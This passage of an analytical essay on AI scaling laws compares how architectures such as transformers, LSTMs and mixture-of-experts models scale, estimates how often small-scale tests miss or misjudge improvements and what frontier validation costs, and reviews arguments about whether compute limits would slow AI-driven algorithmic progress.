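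For Wikipedia text, γ was measured at 0.265 and β at 0.94, which predicts an exponent of 0.141. For a collection of simple stories, the predicted exponent was 0.185. Both predictions agreed with the measured curves within the error range, and on the stories the theory held for both GPT-2-style and Llama-style transformers. Estimating γ required trained models, but different architectures gave about the same value.

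Exponents also differ between studies of ordinary transformers. Gundlach's 0.093 is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found with the same tokenizer and similar text, while Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different text. This gap is larger than the one between Gundlach's transformer and LSTM, although differences in fitting and tuning could explain part of it. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) also found that training data mattered more than the choice between a Llama-style transformer and Mamba. But it compared how loss on one text relates to loss on another, so it is only indirect evidence about compute.

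One reason to doubt a purely data-based explanation is that Hestness and colleagues tested similar designs. Their language models were all recurrent, and both speech recognizers relied on LSTM layers. Designs with the same bottleneck may well have the same exponent.

Two architectures can also have the same exponent for data but different exponents for compute. In the Baidu experiments, the best model size grew as the 0.69 power of the data for a two-layer LSTM and as the 0.78 power for a four-layer LSTM. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, the shared data exponent of 0.066 gives compute exponents of 0.066/1.69 for two layers and 0.066/1.78 for four. The four-layer exponent is about 5 percent smaller, which is enough to turn a twofold gain in compute efficiency from the extra layers at 10^19 FLOP into a slight loss at 10^25.

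Michaud's evidence from real language models is weak. The team grouped 10,000 predictions of a small model by the skill they seemed to require, then measured how quickly the groups shrank from the most common skill to the rarest. The theory predicted a slope of -1.08, and the team measured -1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The measurement can't confirm the predicted α, which is only 0.08 (the amount by which the slope is steeper than -1), because the uncertainty is larger than α itself. The team also acknowledges that much of what models learn may not come in separate skills.

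Bahri and colleagues found that the exponent rose with a network's width up to a point, and that networks that learned their own features scaled noticeably better than networks with random features. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls the structure of the data a leading explanation but makes the same qualification. It adds that the exponent can depend on how researchers preprocess the data.

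In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) dispute the role of the data. They argue that the softmax makes loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, and that loss also falls in inverse proportion to a model's width and depth. Together these relationships give a compute exponent of 1/6, whatever text the model is trained on. When they fitted the time exponent freely in four models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37, close to the predicted 1/3. Their evidence on width and depth is thinner, and 1/6 is far above what Gundlach and colleagues measured in small models. Liu and Gore suggest that the data matter early in training, when a model's predictions are still vague.

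Both theories imply that ordinary changes to a transformer bring a constant gain. Liu and Gore expect the same of attention residuals and mixture-of-experts models, as long as the basic mechanisms stay the same. The nearly equal exponents in Kimi's experiments agree with this. The growing gain that several teams report for mixture-of-experts models is harder to reconcile with this expectation.

### Limits that tighten with scale

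The argument from skills assumes that each new skill takes the same number of parameters, however many skills the model already has. Suppose instead that the number needed for the k-th skill grows as k^s. The total for the first n skills then grows roughly as n^(1+s), and the exponent drops from α to α/(1+s). With s = 0.4, the thousandth skill takes 16 times as many parameters as the first, and the exponent is 29 percent smaller. The LSTM's compute exponent is 28 percent below the transformer's, so a moderate rise in parameters per skill could produce a gap of that size, though nobody has measured this rise in an LSTM. In this calculation, an improvement that reduces the parameters for every skill by the same proportion gives a constant gain, while one that stops the number from rising with each new skill gives a gain that grows with scale.

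A fixed-size memory may hurt a model more as texts get longer. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas et al., 2025) estimates how much information the first half of a text carries about the second half, and finds that this information grows as a power of the text's length over thousands of tokens. It also proves that a model's record of the past must grow at least as fast for the model to make full use of longer texts. Earlier estimates of the exponent include 0.5 and 0.95. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens would then require a record 10 to 80 times as large. A transformer's cache grows 100-fold, while an LSTM's memory stays the same size.

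The limit can also tighten when passages stay the same length. By Cagnetta's formula, a model trained on ten times as much Wikipedia text can use about 3.4 times as much context, so it needs to store more. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this only up to a few tens of tokens, however, and Chen and colleagues argue that correlations between pairs of tokens miss much of the dependence between longer stretches of text.

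A limit has no effect until a model reaches it. The xLSTM also has a fixed-size memory, but a much larger one, and its loss was still lower than a transformer's on passages of 8,192 tokens.

Networks with built-in rotational symmetry scaled better than unconstrained ones at predicting the forces on atoms. Memory can't explain this, but geometry might explain part of it. Rotations account for three of the dimensions along which molecular structures vary, and a symmetric network doesn't have to learn them. If the scaling exponents for parameters and data are both 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions, the exponent for compute is 2/d. The unconstrained network's compute exponent of 0.14 then corresponds to about 14 dimensions, and removing three raises the exponent to about 0.18. That is close to the weakest symmetric network's 0.17 but far below the best one's 0.40, so other features of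 the best network's design must have helped.

### Changes that make larger runs possible

Some changes help more by allowing larger runs than by saving compute. In September 2026, Patel and Han reported an experiment that separated progress in model recipes (architecture, optimizer and training settings) from progress in data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe, from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and one public text collection, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text collection, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss.

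At 10^19 FLOP, the newest recipe improved compute efficiency 3.7-fold and the newest data improved it 12-fold. The two gains overlap. Patel and Han estimate the joint improvement at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain expected if the two multiplied. With the 2025 data, the newest recipe therefore seems to have improved efficiency only about 1.25-fold, with a wide margin of error.

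Patel and Han nevertheless argue that model research mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models, contexts and chip clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory and bandwidth run out, and training becomes too slow. They credit mixture-of-experts models, sparse attention, better normalization and initialization, and faster attention code with pushing back these limits.

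A small test can't measure the benefit of preventing training from breaking down at large scale. At 10^19 FLOP, both the old and new recipes train properly, so the test measures only the compute the new one saves at that scale. If the old recipe breaks down at 10^25 FLOP, no amount of compute lets it match the new one, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

Their experiment did not test this argument, but other results support it. Adam and SGD had similar exponents in Gundlach's experiments, but the team found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128. Developers need much larger batches to spread a run over thousands of chips. Gundlach and colleagues also note that RMS normalization saves little compute but makes training noticeably more stable, and that FlashAttention saves time without changing the FLOP count.

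The 12-fold gain from data may not hold at larger scale either. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste. A large model needs so much text that, after strict filtering, it would have to train on the same text many times. But Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which the best dataset had a claimed tenfold gain, though most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data might account for most software progress.

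The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and court opinions, scored much worse than those trained on the 2019 data, probably because the benchmark questions rarely cover such material. Patel and Han mainly tuned the peak learning rate, kept all texts to 2,048 tokens and left out reinforcement learning, which they consider the source of many recent gains. They also say some changes in the newer recipes may help only at larger scale or in longer contexts.

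### Do most improvements fail at scale?

The two re-tests support a different claim, that most published improvements fail in another team's code before anyone makes the model larger. In each study, about 70 percent of the designs showed no clear gain at the first size tested. The Tencent team then enlarged eight designs that had scored above the baseline, and only HybridNorm failed, though the increase in size was too small to reveal a slow decline.

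Clear cases of an advantage fading as models grow are rarer than the phrase "often fail to transfer" suggests. The best example of such a case is lightweight convolution. Muon's lead stayed roughly constant when Qiu and colleagues adjusted its settings for model size. Context-First DeltaNet lost most of its retrieval lead in a fuller test at the original size, so a larger model was not the cause.

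The problems with hyper-connections and MiniMax's hybrid appeared only in larger models, but they aren't good reasons to abandon the underlying ideas, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have built very large models with modified versions of them.

Some negative results were themselves misleading, such as the predicted fade of mixture-of-experts models and, probably, the failure of attention residuals in Tencent's implementation.

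Nobody can calculate a reliable failure rate from these cases, because they are not a representative sample. Researchers are more likely to write about successes and surprising reversals, and companies publish few of the ideas they drop. A fair estimate would require choosing the designs in advance, tuning each one and its baseline equally well, and testing them over several orders of magnitude of compute. The Tencent study comes closest, but it tuned none of the designs separately and covered less than half an order of magnitude.

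## Whether noisy small-scale tests would delay recognition of a breakthrough

Researchers who have seen many small-scale gains disappear at larger scale have good reason to doubt the next one, and they could doubt a real breakthrough too. Random variation between runs easily hides an improvement equivalent to a few percent of compute, but it is unlikely to hide a twofold gain. Researchers can much more easily miss a design that does worse than the baseline in small models but better in large ones, because repeating the small test won't reveal its advantage.

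### Screening a hundred ideas

Suppose a team tests 100 ideas on small models, and five of them are real improvements. The test passes half of the real improvements and, by chance, 5 percent of the useless ideas. On average, 2.5 real improvements and 4.75 useless ideas pass, so a researcher who believed every positive result would be wrong about two times out of three.

Most ideas that pass the test in this example are useless because good ideas are rare to begin with. Only 5 ideas in 100 are good, so even though a good idea is ten times as likely to pass as a useless one (50 percent against 5), only about 34 percent of those that pass are good. That figure would be 9 percent if 1 idea in 100 were good, and 71 percent if 20 were. Nobody knows what share of new architecture ideas are good, and it probably differs a lot between teams.

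If the team retests the ideas that passed, using fresh seeds, an average of 1.25 real improvements and 0.24 useless ideas pass again. An idea that passes twice therefore has an 84 percent chance of being a real improvement, but by then the team has rejected three quarters of its good ideas. Recovering them is hard because the first test alone rejects about 93 ideas, of which 2.5 are good, so the team would have to re-examine about 37 rejects to find each good one.

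Repeating a small-scale test removes only the errors that come from chance. A design that passed because the baseline had a poor learning rate will pass again.

### How large a gain noise can hide

Assuming that a test misses half of the real improvements is fair for small gains but far too pessimistic for large ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Josephson quotes, has written that AI companies often find changes worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes about 2 times, and occasionally about 10 times. A change worth g times the compute lowers the reducible loss by the fraction 1 - g^(-b), where b is the scaling exponent. An exponent of 0.05 is near the low end of those measured for transformers, so it gives cautious estimates.

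*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports five runs of a 50-million-parameter model, each trained on six billion tokens with a different seed. The standard deviation of the loss across seeds was 0.0027, so two runs typically differ by about 0.0038. Each run used about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, and at that compute the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their own text gives a reducible loss of about 1.7.

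| Gain in compute | Fall in reducible loss | Fall in loss | Multiple of the typical difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5% | 0.008 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.4% | 0.058 | 15 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.18 | 48 |

With this much noise, a test that passes 5 percent of useless ideas would catch half of the gains of about 1.08x and would almost never miss a 2x gain. The good ideas the team loses in the screening example would therefore be small ones, as long as the team measures loss and the gain already appears at the test's scale.

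Other measurements of the noise vary, but none is large enough to change this conclusion. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports one of the highest, a standard deviation of 0.008 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens of text. Changing only the starting values or only the order of the text produced almost as much variation as changing both, so a team can't remove the noise by fixing one of them. Even with a standard deviation of 0.008, a gain of about 1.3 would stand out by two standard deviations if the reducible loss were the same. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports noise of 0.0002 to 0.003 between runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on different samples of text.

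*Straight to Zero* (2025) also found very little variation between seeds at 111 million parameters, except that the loss sometimes spiked and never fully recovered when the learning rate was very high and constant. If a team tests a new design at a learning rate that suits the baseline, the new design could spike more often than the baseline, and the team could reject it because of a single unlucky run.

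Accuracy on tasks is a much noisier measure than loss. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) found standard deviations of up to two percentage points between runs of a one-billion-parameter model on most individual tasks. In the Tencent tests, 2.5 times the compute added 1.6 points, so a twofold gain might add 1.2 points, which noise could easily hide on a single task. Averaged over the 12 tasks Zhao and colleagues used, that increase would be about four times the typical difference between two runs. Magnusson and colleagues got more useful results from small models by recording the probability a model gave to the right answer instead of counting how often it chose that answer.

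An apparent tenfold gain raises a different doubt, that it may come from a bug. Suppose one idea in 1,000 really brings such a gain, while one in 100 only appears to because of a bug, perhaps one that lets the model see the token it is supposed to predict. Then only about 9 percent of apparent tenfold gains are real. Running more seeds wouldn't expose the bug, because it is present in every run. A separate implementation by someone else probably would, and at this size it needs little compute.

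### A design that starts out worse

Now suppose that a new design is worth only 0.3 times the baseline at 10^19 FLOP, meaning that it needs more than three times the compute to do as well. Its scaling exponent is 0.06 and the baseline's is 0.05. If both have the same irreducible loss, its compute-equivalent gain is

f(C) = 0.3·(C/10^19)^(1/6)

because 1 - 0.05/0.06 is 1/6. The gain reaches 1 at about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

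| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain of the new design | Its reducible loss compared with the baseline's |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.20 | 10% higher |
| 10^19 | 0.30 | 7% higher |
| 10^20 | 0.44 | 5% higher |
| 10^22 | 0.95 | 0.3% higher |
| 10^25 | 3.0 | 6% lower |

A team that tests the new design only at 10^19 FLOP measures a loss about 0.11 higher than the baseline's, which is about 30 times the typical difference between two runs. That result is correct at that size, so running more seeds would only make the team more confident in dropping a design that gives a threefold gain at 10^25 FLOP.

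A model ladder gives the team a chance to notice a breakthrough. *ArchSpace* (2026), a system for recording and comparing research on architectures, tests designs at five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP and fits a scaling law to each design. One run at every budget takes about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP in total, which costs roughly $300 at the chip prices Denain and Wu assume. With six model sizes at each budget, the most *ArchSpace* tries in its broader search, the total cost is still below $2,000.

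On this ladder, the new design's deficit would shrink from 10 percent of the reducible loss to 5 percent. Seed noise would barely obscure this trend. With one run per budget and the same noise as in the OpenEuroLLM runs, the team would estimate that the crossover lies between about 6 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

Imperfect tuning causes much larger errors. Suppose the team tunes one of the two designs slightly worse in small models, so that its reducible loss is 2 percent too high at the bottom of the ladder but correct at the top. The predicted crossover moves down to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP if that design is the new one, or up to 6 × 10^23 if it is the baseline. A different assumption about irreducible loss could move the crossover further or remove it, as in the comparison of pre-norm and post-norm. Even a clear trend can lead to the wrong conclusion, as the 2022 mixture-of-experts ladder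 shows.

The team's decision rule may matter as much as its measurements. *ArchSpace* counts a design as an improvement if its curve of best losses lies on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other design reaches a lower loss with the same compute. The new design never reaches the frontier within the five budgets. The data would show the gap narrowing, but a team that looked only at which design had the lower loss would still reject the new one.

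Experiments on training data suggest how often small-scale tests misrank the options. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, with 4 million to one billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. For about 80 percent of pairs of collections, the one that was better at 150 million parameters was also better at one billion. None of eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did better for the same compute. Perhaps the rankings rarely changed with scale, in which case extrapolation could only add errors. Architectures may differ more than text collections in their scaling exponents, and an average over 300 pairs is little help in judging the risk of a rare but important crossover.

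The learning rate can also distort such rankings, according to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 runs. When the small models were trained with ordinary learning rates, choosing the data collection that ranked best could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25, about 90 times the seed variation in the OpenEuroLLM runs. With very low learning rates, the small and large models' rankings agreed closely, with correlations above 0.92. An unsuitable setup probably also distorts comparisons of architectures more than an unlucky seed does.

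### Whether past breakthroughs were visible in small models

Gundlach and colleagues argue that improvements whose value grows with scale may look modest in small experiments, so researchers may need a lot of compute both to discover them and to benefit from them. Josephson went further, writing that the largest past advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. In the current version of the paper he based this on, Sanderson and colleagues are more cautious. They say that researchers may often first identify such advances in smaller experiments, and that the label "compute-dependent" refers to where the main benefits appear.

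In the online discussion of Josephson's essay, one critic called the stronger claim false because the three largest advances on the team's list, the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention, had all come from runs of about 10^19 FLOP, which one modern chip can do in a few hours. The critic's main argument was that if a gain grows predictably with scale, researchers can find it with small experiments and extrapolate, even if it is tiny or negative at small scale.

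The original papers largely support the critic's figure. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) describes two transformers trained on one machine with eight chips. The smaller took 12 hours and 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train. It scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, a combination of models that took far more compute to train, scored 26.4.

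The results for French translation were less clear. The smaller transformer scored 38.1, while the earlier single models scored between 39.2 and 40.6. Those models had used at least 30 times as much compute, so a comparison that ignored compute would have made the transformer look worse than its predecessors. The larger transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, scored higher than all the earlier single models.

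The training times, chip counts and speeds in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* imply that its three main mixture-of-experts language models took about 0.6, 2.4 and 8.4 × 10^18 FLOP to train. Some of the translation runs were larger, up to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The smallest language model did slightly better than the best earlier LSTM after the same number of passes through the text, with about a twelfth of the compute. The benefit of extra experts also grew when the training text increased from 10 billion to 100 billion words of news, an early sign that the benefit depended on scale.

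Multi-query attention is an awkward example for either side because its purpose is to speed up text generation. The attention heads share their keys and values, so the chip loads less from memory for each new token. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, tested it in models of about 200 million parameters that trained in two to three hours. By the 6·N·D rule, each run used about 4 × 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP. The loss on translation was about 1 percent worse, but generating a token took 3.8 microseconds of chip time instead of 46.

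That twelvefold speed-up was clear in a small model, and Shazeer also explains why it should carry over to larger ones. Sharing keys and values across h heads divides their memory traffic by h, and this traffic becomes a bottleneck as texts get longer. Sanderson and colleagues measured the method's effect on training loss, which it was not meant to improve.

The critic is therefore right about where these advances first appeared, to within a factor of two for the larger transformer. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also support this for the transformer, which already had a large advantage, 7.9-fold, over their LSTM at the easiest loss they compared. Their fitted curves cross at only about 10^13 FLOP, far below the scale of any serious experiment, although a better LSTM might have moved that point. In speech, however, Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs did better at small sizes, so the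 transformer could have looked worse to a team that tested only small models.

Gundlach and colleagues give a better example, the division of compute between parameters and data. By their formula, switching from the Kaplan team's rule to the Hoffmann team's made practically no difference at 10^19 FLOP, but was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.2 at 10^20 and by about 7 at 10^23. A comparison of the two rules at 10^19 FLOP would have found no difference, and developers followed the worse one for about two years. Yet careful small experiments could have revealed the improvement, since Porian and colleagues later traced the error using models with fewer than a billion parameters.

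Another participant in the discussion pointed out that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute. This shows that the curve for one design can be very regular, but comparing two designs takes more precision. A 1 percent error in predicted loss hardly matters to a company that wants to know roughly how good its next model will be. But with a scaling exponent of 0.05, that error corresponds to a difference of about 20 percent in compute, which is as large as most of the gains Amodei describes.

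### Breakthroughs that nobody noticed

The three advances also come from a biased sample. A design like the one in the second table, tried at 10^19 FLOP in 2018, would have lost clearly, and there would probably be no paper about it. The transformer became well known because its first tests went well. A list of famous successes would look the same whether small tests catch nearly all breakthroughs or only a few.

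The critic acknowledged part of this problem, noting that the three advances are unusually large, that large advances are easier to find early, and that the methods labs now keep secret may be less predictable. None of the three first showed its value in a huge run, which is somewhat reassuring. But researchers seldom try an idea in a huge run after it has failed a small test, so they have had few chances to discover an advance that way.

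To estimate how many good designs small tests miss, a lab could choose some of its rejects at random and train them at a much larger scale. The Tencent team did something similar when it retested two failed designs at three billion parameters. Both failed again, but two designs and a 2.5-fold increase in compute are far too small a test to give an estimate. At 10^23 FLOP, the design in the second table would have a gain of 1.4. A run that size costs about $220,000 at Denain and Wu's prices, so retesting all 93 rejects from the screening example would cost about $20 million, before any tuning. OpenAI spent more than 200 times that on other research compute in 2024. A university group could not afford it and would have to choose designs that seem to remove a known bottleneck, such as a fixed-size memory.

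Even without such a search, growing compute may eventually reveal a missed design. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that these improvements become more obvious as experiments get larger, so researchers need less judgement to spot them. For example, if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM in 2026, because it might still be 100 times better, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. Forethought also suggests that each increase in compute makes new ideas worth having. If so, the early history of the field is a poor guide, because researchers have already searched through the ideas whose value is visible at 10^19 FLOP.

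How long a design goes unrecognized then depends on how quickly routine tests grow. Suppose a lab tests every idea at up to 10^20 FLOP and adopts only designs that beat the baseline at that scale. The design in the second table needs tests about 140 times as large to match the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If the lab's tests grew at the same rate, they would reach that size after about three and a half years and would be large enough to show a twofold gain after more than six. Someone would also have to retest the design, and a lab that has recorded it as a failure has no particular reason to do so.

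## How quickly labs would trust a new architecture, and what follows for sudden jumps in capability

Labs need more evidence than good results in small tests before they use a new architecture in a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The little that labs have published suggests that gathering this evidence takes months. If somebody found a much more efficient architecture, that delay would help determine whether AI systems improved gradually or in one large step.

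### From small tests to a full run

OpenAI's preparation for GPT-4.5 is one of the better-documented cases, because members of the team described it in a recorded discussion. They began work about a year before training started, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-written summary with quotations. According to Timewell, a website that retells part of the discussion, the team took GPT-4's architecture as a stable starting point, added new elements one by one, and checked whether each still helped as the scale grew. Some of these tests were large. A team member quoted in a set of notes titled *GPT 4.5* recalled "a number of very large de-risking runs".

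Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of the pretraining, explained that this was necessary because many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted in Epoch AI's essay on software progress). Introducing changes one by one also shows how much each adds to the others, which matters because gains measured separately rarely multiply when the changes are combined.

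Sholto Douglas, then at Google, described a similar routine in a podcast interview. Researchers have long lists of ideas, try them at increasing scales and extend the trend lines, but they never know whether a trend will hold. Douglas said labs also have to keep training large models, because otherwise a team could steadily improve its small models and end up with a design that no longer scales.

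Even after all this testing, the full run can bring surprises. The GPT-4.5 team expected bugs at launch, and one of them, in a rarely used part of the PyTorch software library, caused several problems that had seemed unrelated. Some changes the team made during the run helped more than expected. Amodei writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI companies have many more chips than they used for their best-known models. He says the extra chips go to research, and sometimes to larger models that aren't ready or "needed more than one try to get right".

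Chinese developers publish more about their tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are each about 60 times as large as the largest model in the published tests of their new designs, while MiniMax's M3 is about four times as large. Any of these companies may have run larger tests without reporting them.

Labs generally don't publish the figures that would show how quickly they trust a new design, such as how many ideas enter each stage of testing, how many fail there, and how large the last test is. Even MiniMax's unusually open account of giving up linear attention doesn't include them.

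### What testing costs

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. They found similar shares at two much smaller companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, using documents the companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Over about a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute, about 23 percent of it on final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12 percent of it on final runs. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rest went to testing architectures.

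Inventing an improvement usually takes far less compute than a frontier training run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and, where possible, added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including experiments with variants. Nine of the 36 took almost none, in some cases because they only make an existing calculation faster, which can be checked without training a whole model. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

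Among innovations that did need substantial compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, by the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. If both rates held for ten years, the compute behind a typical innovation would shrink more than 100-fold relative to that of notable models. So invention doesn't seem to require experiments close to frontier scale.

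Barnett's figures mostly leave out validation. They cover only the experiments that the inventors reported, not earlier failures, and only some of the papers include a test at large scale. The figures measure what it takes to find an improvement, but a lab deciding on its next large model also has to pay for tests of whether the improvement holds at that scale.

### An estimate of the delay

Labs don't publish their schedules, so anyone outside them has to estimate how long these tests take. Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run on 70,000 chips for 120 days would use about 200 million chip-hours and cost about $400 million at $2 per chip-hour.

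Suppose a lab tests a new architecture at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of that compute. With fifty runs at the smallest size, the lab can tune both the new design and the old one, but at the largest size it trains only one model of each. The numbers of chips and runs in the table are assumptions.

| Share of frontier compute | Cost of one run | Chips per run | Days | Runs | Cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
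| 0.1% | $0.4 million | 700 | 12 | 50 | $20 million |
| 1% | $4 million | 3,500 | 24 | 6 | $24 million |
| 10% | $40 million | 17,500 | 48 | 2 | $80 million |

The lab can do all runs of the same size in parallel without using more than half of the 70,000 chips. If it waits for the results at each size before it starts the next, training takes 84 days. With two weeks after each stage to study the results and fix problems, the process takes about four months and costs about $125 million. The full run takes another four months.

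A lab in a hurry could start the tests at all three sizes at once and finish in about two months. It would need 91,000 chips at first, and it would commit $80 million to the largest test before knowing whether the design had passed the smallest. That might be reasonable for one exceptional idea. But if the lab tested ten ideas this way and nine failed at the smallest size, it would spend $800 million on the largest tests, instead of at most $80 million if it tested one size at a time.

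If testing at the largest size reveals a problem that the lab can fix, like the loss surge DeepSeek found with hyper-connections, another round would add about two months. A design that the lab treats as urgent would therefore need an estimated two to six months of testing before the full run. OpenAI spent longer preparing GPT-4.5, but it was testing many changes and had to learn to train one model across several clusters.

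Several things could make the delay longer. A new architecture may need new code before it runs fast on existing chips, as linear attention did. A design that is ready just after a large run starts may have to wait for the next one. An idea that nobody considers urgent could wait much longer for chips. But larger frontier runs don't necessarily lengthen the schedule. If the frontier run and the number of chips both grow tenfold, the tests cost ten times as much but take the same number of days.

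The cost is unlikely to stop a leading lab from testing one promising architecture. OpenAI spent about 40 times that amount on research and development compute in 2024, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But even OpenAI could not test hundreds of ideas this way, so labs still have to judge most designs by their results in small models.

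### Whether experiments limit the pace of progress

The need for large tests also matters in a dispute about how fast AI could improve once AI systems do most AI research. Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems find better algorithms and those algorithms produce more capable or more numerous AI systems, which speed up the search, all without additional chips. Others think limited compute would slow or stop this loop.

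In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho bases one version of this objection on scale-dependent gains. If much of the past improvement in efficiency came from training a few inventions, such as the transformer, with more and more compute, then research effort contributed less than most models of an explosion assume. Progress would then slow if training compute stopped growing, no matter how many AI researchers there were. Ho sees possible ways around this, including designs that scale exceptionally well, many gains that are the same at every scale, and better data. He suggests that the first two are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already.

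According to Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 for models at the growing compute frontier, but only about every 13 months for models held at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the progress at 10^18 FLOP came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. The notes use estimates from before Gundlach and colleagues revised their paper.

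The notes nevertheless leave open whether scale dependence makes an explosion less likely, because larger experiments may let researchers find new kinds of algorithms. A research effort that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might have many more improvements to discover than one that began at 10^27, even if it never got more chips.

Compute may also limit progress by limiting how many experiments researchers can run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace experiments, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ percent. If σ is above 1, more research labour can make up for less compute, but if it is below 1, compute sets a limit on the pace of progress that even unlimited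 labour can't overcome.

From 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make a compute bottleneck unlikely. Then they replaced compute in the model with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x·K_research/K_training

Here K_research is the company's research compute, K_training is its training compute, and x reflects how well the company can extrapolate from smaller runs. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale are good enough, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of -0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

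The two versions give different results because a single operation became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier runs grew so fast that an experiment of nearly that size became more expensive. When measured by the price of an operation, companies bought far more compute per employee as it got cheaper, which is what they would do if compute could replace labour. When measured by the price of an experiment, they shifted their spending towards compute even as it got more expensive, which is what they would do if they couldn't do without the experiments.

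The estimate for near-frontier experiments is weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This keeps E constant, so σ depends only on how staff numbers varied with prices. They acknowledge that the assumption could make the estimate badly wrong. Their estimate for ordinary compute relies on the same assumption, and they don't think it's obvious which of the two versions is correct.

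In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues from history that a shortage of near-frontier experiments does not hold back algorithmic progress. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If that were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. Labs may instead be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a frontier run's compute. More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips, as long as the models in those experiments don't have to become more capable.

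In the online discussion of this argument, a commenter pointed out that the supply of experiments could have fallen worldwide without falling at any one company. A lab that raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can also raise its experiment budget 100-fold. Davidson thought labs had increased their largest runs faster than their total compute, but wasn't confident. OpenAI's figures for 2024 show that a leading lab could still afford large tests. The $4.5 billion OpenAI didn't spend on final runs would have paid for about 110 runs at a tenth of GPT-4.5's scale, if it had all gone to those runs.

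A more serious problem is that the transformer's growing advantage would have kept measured progress fast even if a shortage of large experiments had slowed the discovery of new improvements. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes more direct tests, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and comparing their progress.

Researchers at the labs disagree as well. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine replacing every employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most said the main constraint would be the time needed to run experiments. Estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from about 2-fold to 20-fold.

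Much depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. One of the five researchers thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed them up by only 5 percent, and expected the company to make ten years of progress in four or five. Another estimated a tenfold speed-up and expected 60 years of progress in three. One interviewee cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, as a method that works with GPT-3 but may not help a model as small as GPT-2. Running more small tests would not have shown how valuable that method was.

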